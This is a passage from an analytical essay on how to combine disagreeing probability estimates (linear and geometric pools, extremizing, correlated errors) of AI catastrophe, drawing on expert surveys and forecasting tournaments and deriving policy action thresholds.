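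Extremizing has the same difficulty, because the usual formula pushes the pooled probability away from 50% even though the members may have started from a different probability. The table shows the results of both methods for the panel, with the adjustment measured from three possible starting points.

| Probability everyone started from | Extremized by 1.5 | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% | 1 in 2 million |
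| 10% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 11% | 98% |

If the members all started at 1%, then B has learned nothing, A has seen reassuring evidence, and C, D and E have each seen alarming evidence. If their evidence is independent, combining it would make the catastrophe almost certain. The same five credences can therefore support 1 in 2 million or 98%, depending on the starting point, and nobody can say which starting point is right for an event without precedents.

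The organiser also has to know how much evidence the members share. If the disease tests always make the same mistakes, a second positive result adds nothing, and the probability should stay at 1%. Neyman warns that people who treat such tests as independent update too far. Tammet and colleagues worked out the correct factor for two sources in several settings, starting from 50%. If the sources have independent evidence, the factor is 2, which is the same as multiplying their odds. If both saw the same evidence, it is 1, meaning no extremizing. If their evidence is independent but each reports only half the log-odds it justifies, the factor is 4, and if each reports double, it is 1. When each source had one shared and one private observation, the best factor was 1.2, but no single factor was exactly right because the correct adjustment depended on what the two had seen.

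Results from forecasting tournaments support extremizing. Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies, led by Jonathan Baron and Ville Satopää, in which it improved the scores of pooled forecasts. Satopää's study covered about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions. Tournament questions resolve soon enough for an organiser to find an extremizing factor that works. That factor reflects how those forecasters shared information and how confident they were, and it is hard to see why it would carry over to a panel on human extinction.

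### The argument over a default

Some forecasters recommend the geometric pool as the default way to combine probabilities, mainly because of its track record. The table compares four methods on 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast questions that later receive a definite answer. Every forecaster counts equally. The logarithmic penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both penalties.

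| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Geometric pool extremized by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.438 |

The geometric pool scored best on both measures, and extremizing made it worse. But the differences were small. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the geometric pool's Brier score from 0.130 to 0.116, a larger gain than came from replacing the linear pool with the geometric one. On 330 later questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the geometric pool scored 0.090 and the linear pool 0.094.

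All the forecasts in this comparison were between 1% and 99%, but the two averages differ most when someone gives a more extreme answer, like A's 0.1%. So the comparison is decent evidence for the geometric pool on ordinary questions, where the choice of average matters little, but weak evidence on catastrophe risk.

Critics of the geometric default object with an example. Suppose you can choose between a sure 10 and a chance at a prize of 500. One expert puts the chance of winning at 10% and another at 0.1%. The linear pool is about 5%, which makes the gamble worth 25 on average, so you should take it. The geometric pool is about 1%, which makes it worth 5, so you shouldn't. If the sceptical expert instead says one in a billion, the linear pool stays at about 5%, but the geometric pool falls to about 1 in 95,000. The sure 10 would then look better even if the prize were 500,000, which seems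 absurd when one of the two experts still gives the gamble a 10% chance.

The example is persuasive because it leads the reader to suppose that either expert may be right. If there is an even chance that the first expert is right, the gamble is worth at least 5% of the prize whatever the other one thinks. A defender of the geometric pool would reply that if both experts have considered the same facts, heard each other's reasons and still differ, a one-in-a-billion answer from someone with a good record might reflect very strong evidence. But scientists sometimes arrive at such numbers by running a calculation and forgetting that it could be wrong.

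An average probability can mislead even when one of two experts is right. Suppose two advisers put the annual chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%. If each is equally likely to be right, the expected lifetime is the average of 10 years and 1,000 years, or 505. Treating the linear pool of 5% as a fixed annual risk gives about 20 years, and the geometric pool gives about 96. The linear pool is right for the first year, but each year without a failure makes the 10% estimate less believable, so the pooled risk should fall. An estimate of the annual risk of an AI catastrophe has the same problem if it pools the views of people who disagree as much as these advisers.

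The same dispute arose over an estimate of AI risk. Bates used a six-step model, adapted from a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, to estimate the probability that humanity loses control of an artificial general intelligence and is permanently disempowered by it. The probabilities for the steps came from 42 survey respondents, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates generated 5,000 estimates by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. The geometric pool of these estimates is 1.6%, and their ordinary mean is about 9.7%.

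Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that would have considered an estimate below 7% or above 35% a major change from its own view. Whether the essay's conclusion was radical therefore depended on the choice of average. Bates argues that single figures are misleading here and that the spread matters more. He prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

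That summary is a reason to prefer 9.7%. If the 5,000 estimates describe possible worlds, each equally likely to be ours, the probability of catastrophe is the average of the risks in those worlds. This average can be nearly 10% even if the risk in our world is probably below 3%, because the risk was 50% or more in about 5% of the simulations.

The 9.7% figure is also flawed, because picking each answer separately mixes different people's views. As with the three judges who assessed the capability and control premises, this ignores how each person's answers are related. If respondents who worried about one step also tended to worry about the others, both of the essay's figures are too low as summaries of what the respondents believed. Multiplying each respondent's own answers before combining the results across respondents would have avoided this.

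### What the spread of answers means

A simulated group shows why neither average can be right in general. Suppose the evidence supports a 12% probability of catastrophe, and each of 101 judges sees all of it but misjudges its strength. Their errors in log-odds are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 2. About two thirds of the judges then have credences between 2% and 50%. Real answers can be more spread out. The middle half of these judges' credences spans about 2.7 units of log-odds, compared with about 3.5 for the answers that AI Impacts gathered in December 2024.

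The group has to decide whether the probability is at least 10%, and the correct answer is yes. A single judge is right 54% of the time, a majority vote about 79%, and the geometric pool about 85%. The geometric pool does better because it uses how far each judge is from the threshold, which a vote ignores. Errors with more extreme outliers would favour the vote, because a few answers near zero could pull the geometric pool far down but would hardly affect the median, which determines the vote.

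The linear pool settles near 23%, almost twice the correct figure. An error of two units of log-odds upward moves a judge from 12% to about 50%, while the same error downward moves her only to about 2%, so errors that cancel in log-odds still raise the average probability. The linear pool still falls on the correct side of 10% nearly every time, but only because it is too high. If the evidence supported 5%, the linear pool would settle near 13% and wrongly exceed 10% more than nine times in ten, while the geometric pool would almost always fall below 10% and the majority would almost always vote no.

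Now suppose the same 101 credences come from rival pictures of how AI will develop, and that exactly one picture is right, with each equally likely to be right. As with the urns, the probability of catastrophe is then the mean, about 23%, and the geometric pool's 12% is far too low. An organiser who saw only the list of credences couldn't tell the two situations apart.

In the first situation, a small group's geometric pool is also only a rough estimate of the evidential probability. With five judges and errors of the same size, the pool is 5.1%, but the evidential probability could easily be 2% or 12%. Averaging over its possible values gives a probability for the event of about 7%, if every value of the log-odds was equally plausible at the outset. So even an organiser who thinks the panel's disagreement is all random error has a reason to go a little above the geometric pool.

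Tammet and colleagues measured the loss from using the wrong method by simulating pairs of reports and comparing each pooled probability with the correct one. The loss is the extra logarithmic penalty per question, in bits. With a loss of 0.089 bits, someone betting on the pooled probabilities at even odds would have a little over half as much money after ten bets as someone who knew the correct ones.

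| How the two reports arose | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each report applies to a different case, and only one case holds | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, common starting point of 50% | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| The same, but each report doubles the justified log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

Multiplying gives the largest loss whenever its assumptions fail. Using either average in place of the other adds little loss, but these results are averages over many pairs of reports, and the loss would be larger for credences as far apart as the panel's. It would be about 0.16 bits if 18.2% were correct and the group reported 5.1%, and about 0.11 bits if 5.1% were correct and the group reported 18.2%.

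### Which case AI risk resembles

An organiser could look at what happens when people who disagree about AI discuss it. If they hold different evidence, exchanging it should bring their credences together. If they have made random errors about the same evidence, discussion should expose at least some of those errors. If they have different worldviews, they may understand each other perfectly and still not change their credences.

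The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such a test. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 22 people who strongly disagreed about the risk worked together. Eleven were domain experts worried about AI, and eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-term questions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds.

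Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so a simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

Separate evidence does not explain the gap between the groups well either. They agreed on much of the technology. The median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The researchers expected the answer to one of the best short-term questions to close only about 5% of the gap. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, says that experts often give their best guesses because there is little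 empirical evidence for such assessments. Multiplying the odds of people in this position would count the same few considerations many times.

The researchers traced much of the disagreement to worldviews. Sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The disagreement looks more like a clash between two worldviews than random error around one reading of the evidence, which favours the linear pool.

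Treated as two people's credences, the final medians of 20% and 0.12% have a linear pool of 10.1% and a geometric pool of 1.7%. If either the concerned or the sceptics are right, the overall probability is 20% times the chance that the concerned are right plus 0.12% times the chance that the sceptics are. To get 1.7%, one would have to give the concerned only about an 8% chance of being right. There may be good reasons for that, such as the superforecasters' records, but the geometric pool produces the 8% automatically because the sceptics' number is so low, without anyone having to defend it.

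The study can't settle the question for AI researchers in general, because the organisers deliberately recruited people with strongly opposed views, so two camps were bound to appear. Answers to the AI Impacts survey are spread over the whole range, with a quarter of respondents between 1% and 10% and another quarter between 10% and 25%. Both pictures could also be wrong, and the participants' credences may already allow some chance that the other side is right.

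The gap was also much smaller on a broader question. When the groups considered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or very low well-being along with extinction, the medians were 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. The linear and geometric pools of those two figures are both 35%. The choice between the averages therefore matters only for some catastrophe questions, and an organiser can check by computing both.

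A panel's estimates can differ because of both rival worldviews and random error. People who share a worldview still turn it into different numbers, and that part of the spread may well be error. An organiser could take the geometric pool within each camp and then a linear pool of the camps. On the invented panel, suppose A and B form the sceptical camp and C, D and E the worried one. The camps' geometric pools are 0.3% and 26%, and weighting the camps by size gives 16%. If C belongs with the sceptics instead, the pools are 1% and 39%, and the result is again 16%. Weighting the camps equally would give 13% in the first case and 20% in the second.

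## Checking the panel: shared evidence and track records

Errors cancel out in an average or a vote only if the panel members make them independently. Researchers who read the same papers probably share some of their errors, so a large panel can contain far fewer independent opinions than it has members.

### Shared mistakes

In Dietrich and List's jury model, even an ideal reading of the shared evidence can be wrong. If it is wrong in one case out of five, adding competent jurors raises the majority's chance of being right to about 80% at most.

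Averages have the same limit. Suppose all five members of the invented panel relied on a paper whose mistake doubled everybody's odds of catastrophe. Without the mistake, their credences would have been about 0.05%, 0.5%, 5%, 14% and 38%. The linear pool would have been 11.6% instead of 18.2%, and the geometric pool 2.6% instead of 5.1%. The motion "at least 10%" would have failed 2 to 3 instead of passing 3 to 2. The mistake distorts the result of every method, and nobody could detect it from the five numbers.

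A standard formula shows how much shared error reduces the value of a large group. Suppose each of n judges has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the average error is

(σ²/n²) × [n + n(n − 1)r] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

For m independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

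| Correlation between two judges' errors | 5 judges | 100 judges | 1,489 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 1,489 | none |
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 50 | 94 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If respondents' errors had a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the 1,489 answers to the 2024 AI Impacts survey would be worth about as much as ten independent ones. Doubling the number of respondents would add almost nothing. Adding an equally large group from another field, whose errors were uncorrelated with the researchers', would raise the effective number to about 20. An organiser with money for more respondents should therefore look for people who learned about AI in a different way.

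When the 101 simulated judges made independent errors, their majority was on the right side of the 10% threshold about 79% of the time and their geometric pool about 85%. If the errors have the same size but a correlation of 0.1, both are right only about 62% of the time, and no number of extra judges would bring either above 63%. The geometric pool's advantage over the vote disappears because the shared error affects both equally.

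The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration. Measuring the correlation requires comparing the judges' errors, which requires knowing the right answers. The spread of the answers doesn't help much, because an error that everybody makes leaves the spread unchanged. For the same reason, a survey's margin of error covers only chance differences in who was sampled.

### 241 models that agree

AI systems are an extreme case of judges with shared evidence. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk of Friedrich Schiller University Jena put AI Impacts' general question to models from 33 developers in November 2026, asking each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The models' estimates had a median of 10% and a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. The 1,321 researchers who answered the question in 2023 had a standard deviation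 of 23.0 points, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

Kauk concludes that the 241 models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people. In the models' explanations, 18% mention surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and others may draw on these sources without mentioning them. The models' training data probably included published polls on the same question, and developers also influence their models' answers about AI. Treating the answers as independent would give their mean a margin of error of about 0.6 points, making it look far more precise than any survey of people.

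If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.9, all 241 would count as only about 1.1 independent judges. Adding them to a panel of researchers could make the pooled estimate worse, since the models may be repeating researchers' answers to earlier surveys. The researchers' views would then be counted twice, and the pooled figure would move toward 10% without any new evidence.

Some of the results are harder to explain as repetition. A typical model's estimate was 7.0% at the lowest prices and 13.2% at the highest, and more expensive models tend to be more capable. Kauk allows that capable models might understand the risks better, but price is a rough measure of capability and the pattern could have other causes. He also found that newer models agree more closely, which could mean better judgment or more similar training data. He suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers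 keep published estimates out of the training data. Until someone does, the safest reading is that the models' estimates repeat what people have written.

### Who answered

About one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and 51% of their answers put the risk at 10% or more. Based on these two figures alone, the share of all invited researchers who would put the risk that high could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. Narrowing that range requires evidence about the people who didn't reply.

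Katja Grace, who leads the surveys for AI Impacts, has collected evidence on whether people worried about AI were more likely to reply to the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in annoyance at the questions on extinction. Only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them, which limits how many could have come from the AI safety community. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about these effects gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, the same as the whole group. People who already worried about AI therefore can't have produced that median by replying more often.

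This is good evidence for the 5% median but weaker evidence for other results. Because people prefer round numbers, two groups with rather different opinions can both have a median of 5%. It also takes much less response bias to produce a narrow majority than to produce a given median. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were 5% more likely to reply than their colleagues (for example, a reply rate of 10.5% instead of 10%), the 51% in the 2024 survey would correspond to a minority of 49.8% among everyone invited.

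Grace also found biases that lower the survey's estimate of risk. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those who did reply gave higher medians. The survey never invited staff of the leading AI companies who no longer publish, so no such comparison is possible for them. They may know more about unreleased systems than anyone else, but their careers and shares depend on those systems, so it is hard to guess whether including them would raise or lower the result.

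The Harvard audience, whose median was about ten times the researchers' 5%, shows how far self-selection can move a group. About 180 people attended the March 2026 event, which was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Differences in the question explain part of the gap, but the audience was also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other polls had used the same wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Opinion may have changed between the polls, but self-selection probably explains much of such a large gap within one university.

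What happened next bears on shared errors. Nate Soares, one of the book's authors, spoke for 13 minutes. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the Harvard physics teacher Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after, 29 moved to a higher band and six to a lower one. The median rose by one band, to between 60% and 80%, and the audience became more confident. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved up and none moved down, while none of the ten self-described experts moved up and two moved down. (Soares and Kestin also wrote the study.)

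An organiser who polled the newcomers after the talk would get a more confident answer than an hour earlier, but from people whose opinions had become less independent. This would happen whether Soares's argument is sound and taught them something, or is unsound and left them with a shared mistake.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was an attempt to improve on a simple survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. They discussed their forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasons. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting what other participants would say. They used the second bonus, called reciprocal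 scoring, because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet.

As in LEAP, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of people alive would die within five years. In the table, the experts are AI specialists for the two AI outcomes and specialists from all the fields for the other two. All figures are medians.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
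| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The choice of group matters more here than the choice of averaging method. A panel of AI experts would report a risk of catastrophe almost six times as high as a panel of superforecasters would. Combining the two groups' medians gives 7.1% with a linear pool and 5.2% with a geometric pool, a much smaller difference. In a vote on whether the risk is at least 10%, most of the AI experts would have voted yes and most of the superforecasters no.

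*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion didn't close the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. Neither side materially changed the other's views, although both had a financial incentive to persuade. The two groups also differed in ways that had little to do with knowledge of AI. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

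Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that some of the disagreement reflects a general outlook on risk. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates than the rest for every source of risk. The organisers hope that this skill is an early sign of accuracy, but it could instead reflect familiarity with the other participants' views. Nobody can tell which until the long-range questions resolve.

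### Forecasts that came true, and ones that didn't

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that AI systems achieved.

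| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But all four depended on how fast language models would improve, so a person who underestimated that would miss them all. If they amount to one surprise, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1. As in the formula for correlated judges, four questions with correlated answers count as fewer than four.

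The results also show a shared error that pooling can't remove. The Olympiad result occurred, but any weighted average of the two groups' probabilities for it lies between 2.3% and 8.6%.

On climate technology, the experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters on both AI and climate technology, so their better record on AI may come partly from a general habit of expecting progress in their own subject.

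Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits such rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecaster. That is good evidence for pooling in general, although even the median did not clearly beat the extended trend.

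Participants' accuracy on the short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-range risk. An organiser who gave extra weight to the most accurate forecasters, as Cooke's method does, would therefore have no reason to expect the group's figure for AI catastrophe to rise or fall.

Later forecasts of AI progress have also been too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming ability. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 had solved five, so each problem was worth almost seven points. Even so, the forecast looks much too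 cautious. The median also hid higher forecasts, since a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

How much these misses should raise a pooled estimate of catastrophe depends on why the panel's members expected little danger. LEAP's median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so a member who assumed slow progress should now raise their estimate. But the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration already expected AI to outperform people in most economically relevant domains by 2100, and still put the risk near 0.1%. Faster progress would give them much less reason to raise theirs.

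### How many non-events it takes

Even a perfect record of short-range forecasts would do little to show whether 1% or 10% is the better estimate for a rare event. Suppose forecasters B and C assign probabilities of 1% and 10% to each of a series of comparable, independent events. Each time an event fails to happen, the evidence favours B by 1.1 to 1, because B gave that outcome 99% and C gave it 90%. After ten non-events, the evidence favours B by 2.6 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 takes 32 non-events, since 1.1³² is about 21. Distinguishing A's 0.1% from B's 1% to the same standard takes about 330.

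A single event changes the balance sharply. It favours C over B by 10 to 1, which cancels about 24 non-events.

Nobody has a list of 32 events comparable to an AI catastrophe. Thirty-two years without a catastrophe can't substitute for one, because the forecasts cover a century or more, the risk in any single year is much smaller than the risk over the whole period, and the risk changes as AI improves. Nobody would survive an extinction to note that E's forecast was the closest, so any record that humans can keep will favour the members with low credences, whether or not those credences were reasonable.

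Smaller disasters would at least be observable, and some forecasts of the "harm events" in LEAP may resolve within a few years. The results would show who is good at predicting accidents and cyberattacks, but someone could expect many such events and still think extinction almost impossible, without contradiction.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think these problems are serious enough that governments should not use the numbers to make policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept that people may forecast AI catastrophe as an academic exercise and that companies may use the results. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they can examine, and that a 10% forecast isn't one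 unless the forecasters can explain the figure.

They consider three ways of justifying a probability:

- An insurer uses past cases, such as the accidents of similar drivers. For AI catastrophe there are no similar cases. People have tried using the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- An astronomer can use a theory. Thousands of small asteroid impacts and a physical model of their effects make it possible to estimate the risk from an impact far larger than any on record. No comparable theory describes technological progress and how governments respond to it.
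- A forecaster can offer her own judgment and ask people to trust her record. But a record of predicting elections says little about AI, and long-range forecasts take too long to check.

Pooling doesn't help in their view, because most forecasters may share the same biases. They suspect these biases mostly push estimates upward. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can signal commitment to AI safety. Reciprocal scoring might make matters worse in future tournaments, because participants who know the published medians from 2022 have a reason to stay close to them. That would increase the correlation in the effective-number formula while making the agreement look more impressive.

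They support the point about track records with a thought experiment. One forecaster always knows the true probability, and another also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better under the logarithmic penalty. The number is so large partly because chance affects the two scores differently when the events differ. If both forecast the same events, a rough calculation gives about 100,000 forecasts, of which only about 1,000 would concern events with a probability below 1%. Excessive caution about rare events is therefore detectable in principle, but nobody has 1,000 suitable events about AI.

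### Replies

Grace gives two reasons for asking AI researchers anyway. First, the surveys disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction, even if the individual numbers are unreliable. Second, every AI policy depends on a guess about the future, and a government that ignores the researchers' guesses will use its own, usually without stating them. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are very accurate, and suggests treating them as a reason for more careful analysis instead of acting on the exact figures.

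Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that experts and accurate forecasters may both be wrong. He argues that stated probabilities still let people in a policy debate say where they disagree and by how much.

A reader's comment under the essay identifies a weakness in its conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can know that if nobody can estimate the risk. They promise an argument in a later essay, and they also hold that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make a low estimate better supported than a high one.

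Their account of the upward bias is also partly mistaken. They say that a forecaster who is unsure of her estimate will report the higher end of her range, because the logarithmic penalty is severe for giving a tiny probability to an event that happens. If she thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, she minimises her expected penalty by reporting about 0.5%. That is close to the top of her range on a logarithmic scale, but she isn't exaggerating, because it is the average of the two possibilities, as with the urns.

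Later results have weakened another of their claims, that anyone who still used the tournament's figures should prefer the superforecasters' because trained forecasters usually outperform specialists. On the questions that have since resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters did worse on AI progress. But the same results support their main argument, since good short-range forecasters had no distinctive view of the long-range risk.

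Another reader strengthens their case by noting that asteroid risk has a clear baseline, the probability of a catastrophic impact if nobody tries to divert the asteroid. AI risk has no such baseline because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a useful product, so two forecasters may assume different amounts of safety work. Asking for a probability under a stated policy reduces this problem but doesn't supply the missing cases or theory.

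Narayanan and Kapoor's argument succeeds against anyone who treats 18.2% or 5.1% as a measurement. It is weaker against someone who uses the credences to show that informed people consider a wide range of risks possible, because that claim doesn't require any of the credences to be accurate.

### Whether a vote avoids the objection

Voting seems easier for the members because they don't have to invent a number. In an event vote, they judge only whether the catastrophe is more likely than not, and someone can do that confidently without being able to tell 1% from 10%. A threshold vote also has a clear answer when the threshold lies outside the range that the evidence permits. In such cases, voting avoids the false precision that Narayanan and Kapoor complain about.

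A majority vote doesn't avoid the sceptics' other objections. A member who votes yes to "at least 10%" is still making a claim about a probability, and a sceptic can ask her for the same past cases or theory to support it. If the voters share a bias, the majority has it too. The thresholds that people argue about also tend to lie inside the range of disagreement. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters' estimates were at or below 1%. A vote on "at least 1%" would also have divided the two groups.

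Votes are also harder to check than probabilities. If asked whether each of the 32 comparable events would happen, B and C would both vote no every time, so their voting records would be identical, while their probabilities would distinguish them by about 20 to 1. A panel that only voted on whether catastrophes will happen could never learn that one of its members consistently overestimated the risk.

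## Turning the estimate into a policy choice

A 10% risk of catastrophe may justify a cheap safeguard but not a ruinously expensive one. A government therefore needs to compare its pooled estimate with each policy's action threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which the policy is worth its cost. Once an organiser has worked out the threshold, the choice between pooling methods often no longer affects the decision.

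### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and that its probability is p if the government does nothing new. A policy costs C and removes a fraction e of the risk, so with the policy the probability is (1 − e)p. Without the policy, the expected loss is pL. With it, the government pays C and still faces an expected loss of (1 − e)pL. The policy is worth adopting when

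C + (1 − e)pL < pL.

Subtracting (1 − e)pL from both sides leaves C < epL, and dividing by eL gives the rule:

p > C/(eL).

The cost C covers everything people give up because of the policy, including the expense of enforcement and any benefits of AI that arrive later or not at all. L has to be in the same units as C, such as dollars or lives. If e is 0.3, the policy lowers a risk of 10% to 7%. The rule treats a 1% chance of a loss as equivalent to a certain loss one hundredth as big, and people who think a catastrophe is worse than that can give it a larger L.

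Suppose a policy costs 2.4% as much as the catastrophe would. If it removes 80% of the risk, its action threshold is a 3% probability of catastrophe. The threshold rises to 8% if the policy removes 30% of the risk, 15% if it removes 16%, and 30% if it removes 8%. People who agree about the cost and the loss can therefore arrive at thresholds that differ tenfold if they disagree about how well the policy would work. If it removed less than 2.4% of the risk, the threshold would be above 100%, so the policy wouldn't be worth adopting even if the catastrophe were certain.

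Tammet and colleagues use the special case in which e is 1, so the precaution removes the whole risk. In their example, a person can check an AI system's answer before anyone relies on it. A 30% probability of a fault justifies the check if it costs 20% as much as releasing a faulty answer, but not if it costs 40% as much. The earlier choice between a sure 10 and a chance at 500 has the same structure, with a threshold of 2%.

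### When the loss is very large or in dispute

Doubling the loss L halves the threshold, the probability above which a policy is worth its cost. For example, the smallest catastrophe that counts in the LEAP survey kills about 800 million people. If each death is valued at $1 million, an invented and fairly low figure, the loss is $800 trillion, and a policy that costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk has a threshold of 1.25%. But if the catastrophe is a loss of $100 billion, which is enough to count in the Delphi study, the same policy would save at most $10 billion on average and could never be worth $1 trillion. The probability and the loss have to describe the same event, so a 21.5% estimate from the Delphi study can't justify a policy when the loss in the calculation is human extinction.

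For extinction, the main dispute is whether L includes the people who would otherwise have been born later. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the adversarial collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Someone who counts all the lives lost over that time may set a threshold far below even A's 0.1%.

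If L is infinite, every positive probability justifies every policy that does any good at all, however expensive it is. That can't be right, and one reason is that a policy can also make a catastrophe more likely. A country that slows its careful companies may let careless ones elsewhere take the lead. If the policy adds k to the probability while removing the fraction e, it is worth adopting when

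p > k/e + C/(eL).

As L grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but k/e doesn't change. With e at 0.3 and k at half a percentage point, the threshold can't fall below 1.7%. The panel's geometric pool of 5.1% would exceed this minimum, but B's 1% would not. For very large losses, the exact size of L hardly matters, so the argument should be about whether the policy could backfire.

A person who is unsure about the loss L should average the possible losses, not the thresholds. Suppose a policy has a threshold of 10% if the loss is small and 0.1% if the loss is a hundred times larger, and both are equally likely. The average loss is 50.5 times the small one, so the threshold is about 0.2%. Averaging the thresholds would give about 5%. This method helps someone who is uncertain, but it doesn't resolve disagreement in a group whose members value the future differently, which is a matter for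 a vote on the policy.

### The panel at four thresholds

The table applies the rule to the invented panel, whose median again decides a threshold vote.

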